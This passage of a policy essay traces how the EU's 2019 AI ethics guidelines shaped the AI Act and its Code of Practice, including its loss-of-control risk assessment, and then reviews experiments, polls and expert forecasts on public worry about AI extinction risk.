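Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant prolonging the ethical debate to delay or prevent binding rules. This is hard to believe of the group as a whole, given its second document, published in June 2019. Smuha reports that the same 52 experts, including lobbyists, called on the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns. They also wanted it to consider compulsory record-keeping, audits and pre-release checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. They recommended a risk-based system and a survey of the European laws that already applied, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*.

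Shortly before becoming president of the Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days. In February 2020 the Commission instead published a White Paper, a discussion document that disappointed many of the experts, as two of them wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021.

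The proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It put most of its duties on uses it classed as high-risk, including choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit, marking exams and controlling borders. It required labels for chatbots and deepfakes, and left everything else largely unregulated. A program that ranks CVs would therefore have to meet strict standards that would not apply to a music app using the same techniques.

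The Commission said that it had derived the duties it proposed for high-risk systems from the guidelines, after more than 350 organisations had tried the checklist in a pilot phase. Human oversight, good data, transparency, robustness and record-keeping appear in both texts, and the preamble of the final Act refers to the seven requirements of 2019. To that extent, an early framing shaped a later law, as Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh would have predicted. But some of the resemblance has simpler causes. The Commission had asked for the guidelines and then wrote the proposal, and EU product law had long sorted goods by their intended purpose.

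The five concerns in the 2018 draft allow a better test of whether the early wording determined what the law could later do. If it did, the concerns the group kept should have received more weight in the Act than the one it cut.

| Concern in the 2018 draft | Final guidelines, April 2019 | The AI Act, as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Kept | Bans most live facial recognition by police in public places |
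| Covert AI | Kept | Makes companies tell people when they are dealing with a machine |
| Citizen scoring | Kept | Bans it |
| Autonomous weapons | Kept | Excludes all military AI |
| Longer-term concerns | A short paragraph, with the examples in a footnote | Makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce risks, including problems of control |

The prediction fails for the last two rows. The law leaves out autonomous weapons, which stayed in the guidelines, because defence belongs to the member states. It does cover control of advanced AI, which had nearly vanished from the guidelines. Industry members got the phrase "red lines" deleted in 2019, but five years later bans or legal duties covered three of the four items Metzinger and Bergmann had listed. The guidelines seem to have been a good source for legislators, who copied a great deal from them but were not bound by the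 gaps.

### General-purpose models

The most important gap in the 2021 proposal was its treatment of models without a particular purpose. OpenAI's GPT-3, which could draft letters, answer questions and write simple programs, had been available to developers for ten months when the Commission published its text. A law that regulates AI by its use is hard to apply to such a model. Suppose a ten-person firm had built a hiring tool on an American company's large language model. Under the proposal, the firm would have been responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen, while the company that chose the data would have had no duties.

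This is a problem of near-term harm, and it was why governments first took up the subject. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks among member states, added an article on general-purpose AI, mainly to say that being on the market did not by itself bring such systems under the Act. France reversed this the following year. On 6 December 2022 the member states agreed that general-purpose systems should meet some of the high-risk requirements if people might use them in high-risk ways. ChatGPT had been public for only six days, so neither its success nor the warnings of 2023 can have caused this first step.

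In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. That September, von der Leyen read the extinction statement aloud in her annual speech to the Parliament. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted the duties, partly to protect young European AI companies, and preferred codes of conduct without penalties. After three days of negotiation in December, the Parliament and the member states agreed on a compromise with two levels of duties.

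All developers of general-purpose models have to document them, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole on a large scale. It presumes that a model carries such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

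The preamble of the Act echoes Section 5.5, intentionally or not. It lists risks to consider, including models that copy themselves or train other models, and unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". This is roughly the draft's third example in more sober language. The same passage covers discrimination, disinformation, cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. Legislators thus put near-term and long-term concerns under one heading, which the expert group had not managed to do.

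The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and which came out on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory with such a model has to examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.

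A signatory of the Code has to say beforehand how much of each risk it will accept, test the model against that standard and send a report to the Commission's AI Office when it releases the model. The Code also includes red teams, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, much as Avin and Belfield had suggested in 2019. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the binding duties behind the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

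According to Metzinger, professors had declined to sign their names to the subject of long-term AI risk. It became part of European regulatory practice a little over six years later, in quite different wording. The Code doesn't cover whether a machine is conscious or matches people at everything, so an official who thinks AGI is nonsense can still ask a company whether it can shut its model down.

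### Which duties apply when

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, changed some of those dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the duties for high-risk uses were due to start. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) sets out the new dates.

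| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on social scoring, manipulative systems and most live facial recognition by police |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for developers of general-purpose models; the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" apps and on AI that makes sexual images of children |
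| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and border control (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on AI in products that safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts (originally 2 August 2027) |

EU law has required an assessment of loss of control since August 2025, but the duty to check hiring software for bias, which the Commission proposed in 2021, will not apply until December 2027. This order is surprising because the experts of 2019 considered bias a real concern, while many of them considered loss of control imaginary. It is a strong example for critics who argue that attention to long-term risks distracts from near-term ones.

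The high-risk duties were delayed partly because the European standards bodies were late. These duties fall on thousands of companies, which need technical standards that define "good data" or "accurate" for their products. Companies and several governments also wanted lighter rules, arguing that Europe was falling behind. These reasons have little to do with loss of control. The duties on the most capable models affect only a few developers, and a Code was ready in time. As far as is known, writing it did not require taking officials away from the hiring rules, although the AI Office has a limited staff and budget.

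Job applicants still have some protection in the meantime. European law has prohibited discrimination in hiring for decades, whether a manager or a program is responsible, and data protection law limits fully automated decisions. But until 2027, the maker of a hiring program has no duty to look for discrimination before it harms anyone. This is a serious gap, because a rejected applicant usually cannot see how a program ranked her.

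The ban on nudification apps, by contrast, was added late and applied quickly. Apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a nude one were not on the Commission's list in 2021 or in its proposal for the Omnibus. Early in 2026 Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused an outcry by making sexual images of real women and children on request. Legislators added a ban to the Omnibus, though the bill's main purpose was to relax the law, and the ban applied before the end of the year. A near-term harm with visible victims can evidently get into law very fast, even while Europe is also regulating loss of control. Harm from biased software is less visible, because the people affected seldom know they have been harmed.

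### Whether the omission of 2019 delayed anything

The Commission would probably have written much the same proposal in 2021 even if section 5.5 had survived in full. The draft of December 2018 contained that section alongside the idea of organising rules by use, and the two did not conflict. In that draft, the group contrasted AI that recommends songs with AI that recommends a critical medical treatment. Section 5.5 also asked for nothing that belongs in a law. Its paragraph about conscious machines would not have helped the drafters write rules for the ten-person firm and its hiring tool.

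The dates do not suggest a delay either. General-purpose models were missing from the proposal, yet the duties on them took effect a year before the high-risk duties were to start even on the original timetable. This was partly luck, because the negotiations over the Act were slow and still under way when ChatGPT appeared. If the Parliament and the member states had finished in the summer of 2022, they would have passed a law without adequate rules for general-purpose models and then needed to amend it. That could have been slow, since the Omnibus took eight months even though nearly everybody wanted some version of it. Collingridge's dilemma was mild here because the law was still being negotiated, which gives little assurance that the next gap will be as easy to fill.

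The late start may have made the rules for the most powerful models worse. Legislators settled them in about six months, under pressure from companies and three large governments, and chose a computing threshold that was simple to write down. If they had started two or three years earlier, they might have found a better measure, or a worse one, because people knew so little about such models in 2020.

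The most likely real loss was research on long-term risks. The 2018 draft recommended that Europe invest in reducing its uncertainty about them, while the final text recommended only regular assessments, without saying who should do them. A small team of officials following the field from 2019 could have told the Commission in 2020 what GPT-3 was able to do and that a law organised by use would be hard to apply to it. The Commission created its AI Office, which now does this kind of work, in early 2024, almost five years after the final guidelines. However, the guidelines were not binding, and the Commission, whose White Paper disappointed its own experts, might well have ignored this advice too. Officials may also have heard such a warning about GPT-3 and preferred to finish the text they had.

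The AI Act and the Code still contain no duties about artificial consciousness, the one of the three omitted examples that Metzinger cared about most. In *Applied ethics* he argues that nobody knows whether conscious machines will ever exist, but that the risk is too great to neglect. He cites the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who put the chance that some AI systems will be conscious by 2030 well above one in a thousand, and who think even a much lower chance would not be negligible. He worries more immediately that people will wrongly believe machines are conscious, and he suggests forbidding language models to say "I". European law requires only that people know they are talking to a machine.

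## Experiments and surveys on public worry

The lobbyists and academics in the EU's expert group who feared public alarm or distraction were guessing how people would react to warnings. Experiments can test these guesses, and pollsters can check whether worry has grown as warnings have become more common.

### What headlines about catastrophe do

The most direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments in 2024. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not change them to fit the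 results.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated statements about catastrophes, present harms and benefits on up to three measures:

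- capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem, or to be capable of causing it
- likelihood: how likely the outcome is within ten years
- impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and used all three questions in the last.

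The table shows how catastrophe headlines changed the average rating. The last column gives the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want this probability below 0.05. Without the adjustment, 69 tests of headlines that had no effect would produce three or four results below 0.05 by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
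|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
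| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about AI catastrophes made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The effect was modest, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one step on the five-point scale. Concern about present harms mostly didn't fall, and in the first experiment it rose, which suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry. Bad news about one danger of AI may make people think worse of AI in general. *Understanding support for AI regulation*, a 2025 study that was not an experiment, similarly linked fear of uncontrollable AI to greater concern about misinformation.

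The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the third experiment. That may be enough to rule out a distraction effect among Americans, but half the people in the second experiment were British and nobody in the third was, so the effect remains possible among British people.

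The third experiment found no distraction effect, and there is little reason to worry that it was too small to detect one. A rough calculation from the published figures shows that it could have missed a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but would probably have detected a larger one.

Concern about present harms also started from a higher level. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange, since extinction would do far more harm than bias or misinformation. Perhaps people give a high score to anything that sounds serious, or they did not take the catastrophe statements literally.

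These results count against the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion. They only partly support the first step of the public-alarm argument, that discussion raises fear, because the table records beliefs about what AI can do, and a person can hold such a belief without being afraid. Headline experiments cannot determine whether the belief is unfounded, which is a question for forecasters.

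The experiments have other limits. People read a few headlines and answered questions immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week. The control group had also lived through a year of extinction headlines before the study began, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five more headlines, which could be much smaller than the effect of the earlier ones. One of their 19 outcomes was whether people signed a petition, but their argument about distraction is based on the ratings.

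Critics who talk of distraction often mean that an editor runs a story about extinction in place of one about biased hiring software. To test for this effect, it is better to compare people who read about extinction with the group who read about present harms, because a comparison with people who read nothing would not measure what the first story displaced.

Most important, the participants were members of the public, while the distraction argument is largely about legislators, funders and regulators, who have budgets to divide. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, but a survey of opinions cannot show how a warning affected those opinions. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"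 come at the expense of alertness to present problems. This claim is more careful than the title of her article and closer to what the experiments support.

### Which warnings move people to act

Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which warnings would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

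The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each participant saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. The average participant saw each message about three times, alongside different messages. Forcing a choice is useful because people who score warnings one by one tend to rate them all highly.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked them slightly higher, at fourth.

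The test ranked the 18 messages only against each other, so the lowest-ranked could still have stirred people, and the highest-ranked could have been useless. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one odd message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, and a badly worded line could have hurt another theme too. Participants also didn't sign or send anything. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs seldom connected them with politics and thought it was up to them to retrain, so the jobs messages could be the most compelling and still prompt few letters to Congress.

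Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations and want the public to demand protection against catastrophic AI risk, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction warnings to fail. But they spend much of their paper arguing that such warnings must fail, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to what affects their own lives. They took these psychological explanations from other research and did not check any of them in their message test.

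Search data show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the pause letter, the extinction statement of 2023 and Britain's AI summit that autumn. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. A near-term harm with identifiable victims seems to have led more people to search for regulation than eminent scientists' warnings did.

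This is a problem for the public-alarm argument. If voters' fears lead legislators to pass bad laws, those fears are most likely to be about jobs and children, and avoiding discussion of superintelligence would not reduce them. Grady and Castro count such fears as alarmism too, but their objection is then to most public criticism of AI rather than to early attention to long-term risks.

The test also gives campaigners who fear extinction a reason to talk about near-term harm. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this, in the hope that voters worried about work and children will support measures that reduce the larger risks too. This is ordinary politics when the same measure serves both purposes, but when it doesn't, voters who joined a campaign to protect their jobs might reasonably feel misled.

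### What people agree to and what they bring up

Polls on whether AI could end humanity give very different results, largely because of how the question is worded. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be concerned about it, since even a small chance is worrying. Opinion may also have shifted, because a wave of warnings came between the two polls, but a rise from 27% to 73% in four months is hard to believe.

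People also readily agree with ideas that a pollster suggests. YouGov, a polling company, once asked Americans about nine things that might wipe out humanity. In that poll, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion. Since a quarter of respondents said this about aliens, the AI figure alone is probably not proof that the country is frightened of AI.

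Few people mention AI unprompted. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI among their top two issues, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters. The percentages are rounded, but the difference is clearly small. Those who expected extinction may think it is far in the future, think that nothing can prevent it, or not believe in it the way they believe that rents are too high.

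| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, June 2026 | AI is one of my two most important issues | 6% |
| Jain, June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, late 2023 | I am concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | I am concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The pattern also appears outside the United States. In June 2025, Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about AI's effects, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about human relationships.

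When polls ask about both near-term and long-term harms, more people usually worry about the near-term ones. In March 2026, YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but 41% about a technology ending the human race. Six months later, after that September's warnings, Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents.

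Large majorities of both parties said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, according to a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026), from the Associated Press, puts the figure at about eight in ten and reports nearly the same share for protecting workers. The public evidently sees no need to choose between the two. But "keeping AI under human control" could mean preventing a machine takeover or letting a doctor overrule a diagnostic program, so the answer does not show how many people had long-term risk in mind.

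General attitudes toward AI are easier to measure. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys with different wording. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. Many people chose a middle answer when a survey offered one, and few were enthusiastic about AI under any wording. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

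Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because panels that anyone can join sometimes give absurd results. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while the Pew Research Center, which recruits at random, found 3%. YouGov weights its answers to match the population, but people sign up for its panel, so the percentages it reports are somewhat suspect. Changes over time in the answers to the same question are more informative, as long as YouGov's methods stay the same.

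### When worry rose

It is probably too late to find out how Musk's and Hawking's 2014 warnings affected public opinion, because few pollsters were asking the same questions about AI year after year. Our World in Data (2026) describes two recurring YouGov surveys as among the few sources that show trends, and the series on fear of losing one's job to automation starts only in 2021.

The same year, the Pew Research Center began asking Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, most recently in June 2026.

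The jump came in the year when ChatGPT spread, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared. Pew's figures cannot separate the effects of these events. If the warnings had been the main cause, one might expect fear of extinction in particular to have grown after them. On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) found 46% of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race. By 20 November, nearly six months after the extinction statement, YouGov (2023) found 43%. A survey with the same wording a year later, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, found 36%.

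The extinction statement caused no lasting rise in worry on this question. It may have caused a brief one between the two 2023 polls, and the pause letter may already have raised the April figure. But if warnings built up lasting fear, a fall of ten points in twenty months would be surprising.

Worry grew again in 2026, and the rise started before that year's most prominent warnings. Gallup found in May that Americans, especially young adults, had become more negative about AI after two years of improving attitudes. The share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, Semafor reported. Concerns about jobs seem to explain much of the change. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025.

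September 2026 offers a rough test of what warnings add. That month brought the online panic over the odds of extinction, the release of GPT-6 Astra and calls for a slowdown from leaders of AI companies. If such news quickly turned people against AI, polls taken at the end of the month should show it. On the broad questions they don't:

- Quinnipiac found 53% expecting more harm than good from AI in their daily lives, against 55% in March.
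- In the poll that Labow describes, taken from 24 to 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* had 63%, and a YouGov poll in May had 71%.

The three polls on speed came from different organisations and offered different answer choices, so these differences could hide a change of a few percentage points, but not one of twenty.

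Fear of extinction did rise among liberals, but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Opinions on the speed of AI development may have shifted in a similar way. In late May and early June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the Associated Press and NORC poll in late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so.

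The partisan split appears to be new. Clearer Thinking studied 16 worries about AI as recently as October 2025 and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. President Trump has since opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Warnings about extinction reached both conservatives and liberals, so people's reactions may depend heavily on how politicians they trust interpret the warnings. Dislike of the president, or of companies thought to be close to him, could also have made liberals warier of AI, regardless of scientists' warnings. Either way, the theory that expert warnings frighten the public leaves out most of what happened.

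Near-term worries were growing at the same time, so a month of talk about human extinction had evidently not displaced them. Pew surveyed 5,273 Americans in mid-October 2026, about a month after the panic. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports a sharp rise, driven by young adults, in the share who expect AI to harm the environment and school education over the next twenty years.

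### Using AI and fearing it

Grady and Castro's panic cycle predicts that people stop worrying once they know a technology and find it useful. Americans have become more familiar with AI. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share using it daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. But their opinion of it became less favorable the following year.

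The data on individuals don't support the prediction either. In YouGov's survey of nine threats, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents. These figures don't show that using AI frightens people, because those who follow the subject closely are more likely both to try the tools and to hear the warnings, and some may have started using AI because they were worried about being left behind.

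Comparisons between countries have the same problem. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans call AI's present effect on society negative, 10% call it positive, and most of the rest see a mixture. The 32-country survey that Ipsos published in 2026 found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Rich countries have more users, but they also have more office jobs that AI could take, and people in the English-speaking ones hear the warnings about AI in their original language. Slower economic growth may also make any new technology look like a threat.

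Whatever the cause, worried people are not refusing to use AI in numbers large enough to stop its spread, which weakens the argument that frightened people will turn down useful tools. But they do want rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. Opponents of regulation can fairly cite these numbers, but the respondents were also worried about jobs, fraud and their privacy, and the polls do not show how many would drop their support for safety standards if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

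### Why the trends cannot settle the cause

New AI products set off warnings, so the two tend to arrive together. The pause letter, for example, named GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days before. If worry rose that spring, the letter may have caused it, or GPT-4 may have caused both the letter and the worry. Journalists also write more about dangers when readers are already anxious, so worry causes some of the coverage.

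Polls are also too infrequent to separate the possible causes of worry. Pew asks its question about once a year, and between polls an attentive American might have tried a chatbot, read about extinction, heard of layoffs at a friend's company and seen a deepfake of a politician. A short-lived scare can come and go without appearing in the figures. The news also reached every part of the country, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of American and British surveys, found mixed evidence even on whether people are becoming more positive or more negative about AI, which is easier to establish than why their views change.

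The experiments avoid these problems, but only for exposures lasting a few minutes. To test longer exposure, researchers could pay a random half of a large panel to follow news about long-term AI risk for three months, then ask everyone what worries them, whether they use AI and what they want from the government, and repeat the questions six months later. If the critics are right, the people who followed the news should end up more frightened, less willing to use AI or less interested in present harms than the rest of the panel. The second round would show whether any of these effects lasted.

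## Expert forecasts and what has happened since

Forecasts and later events can help to show whether public worry about AI is unfounded, but critics use that word in at least three senses:

- **False belief.** The worry rests on something untrue, for instance that a chatbot now on sale could wipe out humanity.
- **Disproportion.** People worry more than informed estimates of the danger justify.
- **Refutation.** The feared event had its chance to happen and didn't.

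The best-known warnings mostly cannot be faulted for spreading false beliefs, because they concerned machines that nobody had built. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the risk from present models was low, but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%. Concluding from this that today's models are about to kill everyone would be a misreading of his statement.

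Long-term forecasts take longer to refute than people tend to assume. Suppose that in 2014 someone put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next hundred years at 5%, spread evenly. That person would have seen about a 99.4% chance of no catastrophe in the first twelve years, and someone who saw no danger at all would have put it at 100%. The absence of a catastrophe since 2014 is therefore barely evidence for either view. It does not refute the early warnings, but the people who made them also took little risk of being proved wrong.

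Short-term forecasts are easier to test. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, a sceptical essay by a mathematician). His forecast will look poor if three years pass with neither and everyone is still alive, but if governments do step in, nobody will learn whether he was right. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related criticism that some people quote a high figure because they think the world can't prevent a disaster, and others because they think it can but won't.

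### How the expected date moved

Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI for over fifty years. In 1972 Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London, and most thought it would take at least 50 years (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran the first widely cited modern poll, asking four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

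*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a harder test from a 2016 survey, in which unaided machines had to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Surveys in 2022 and 2023 repeated the question.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 | about 21% | 2061 |
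| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 14% | 2047 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the median forecast hardly changed for six years and then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Among researchers who replied in both 2016 and 2019, the median had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

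These dates are not very reliable. In 2016, the median forecast was 45 years when the question was about machines that could do every task, but about 120 years when it was about occupations, although the two questions were meant to be logically equivalent. The gap suggests that respondents did not have a firm date in mind.

The medians also don't show how likely the experts thought an early arrival was. In the same comparison, the 2016 sample gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2058 and a 10% chance by 2032. The White House assumed that year that AGI was at least decades away, which matched the middle of expert opinion but ignored the chance of an earlier arrival. A minister who had taken the whole range seriously would have had sixteen years to prepare for that 10% chance, which is not long to build a new field of research and write laws.

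The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is the newest detailed survey of when AGI might arrive. It covers the April and May 2026 round of a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. Multiplying these chances by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The median date was 2047 three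 years earlier, but the panel and the definition were different, so the later date doesn't show that experts have become more relaxed.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In 2023 AI Impacts, which ran the later surveys in the table, also asked researchers how likely outcomes as bad as human extinction were. The median answer was 5% and the mean 9%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). When 1,321 of the researchers answered a direct question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

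Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the doomsayers' point of view. If other sceptics did the same, the 5% median is too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions got similar answers, with three medians of 5% and one of 10%. That is a fair answer about wording, but it doesn't account for the people who never replied. As a crude lower bound, if every researcher who stayed away would have said zero, the mean for everyone invited would fall from 9% to a little over 1%, which is still high for an outcome like extinction.

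A more serious problem is that the percentages can depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an experiment on the odds of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%, while those who had to fill in "1 in X" gave a median of about 1 in 15 million. AI researchers may be more consistent with small probabilities, but "5%" may often mean little more than "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out".

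Researchers' worries about AI, like the public's, also depend on whether someone mentions extinction first. University College London asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". This is compatible with the 5%, because a researcher can think extinction possible and still worry more about something that is happening this year.

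In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a narrower event, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

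| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
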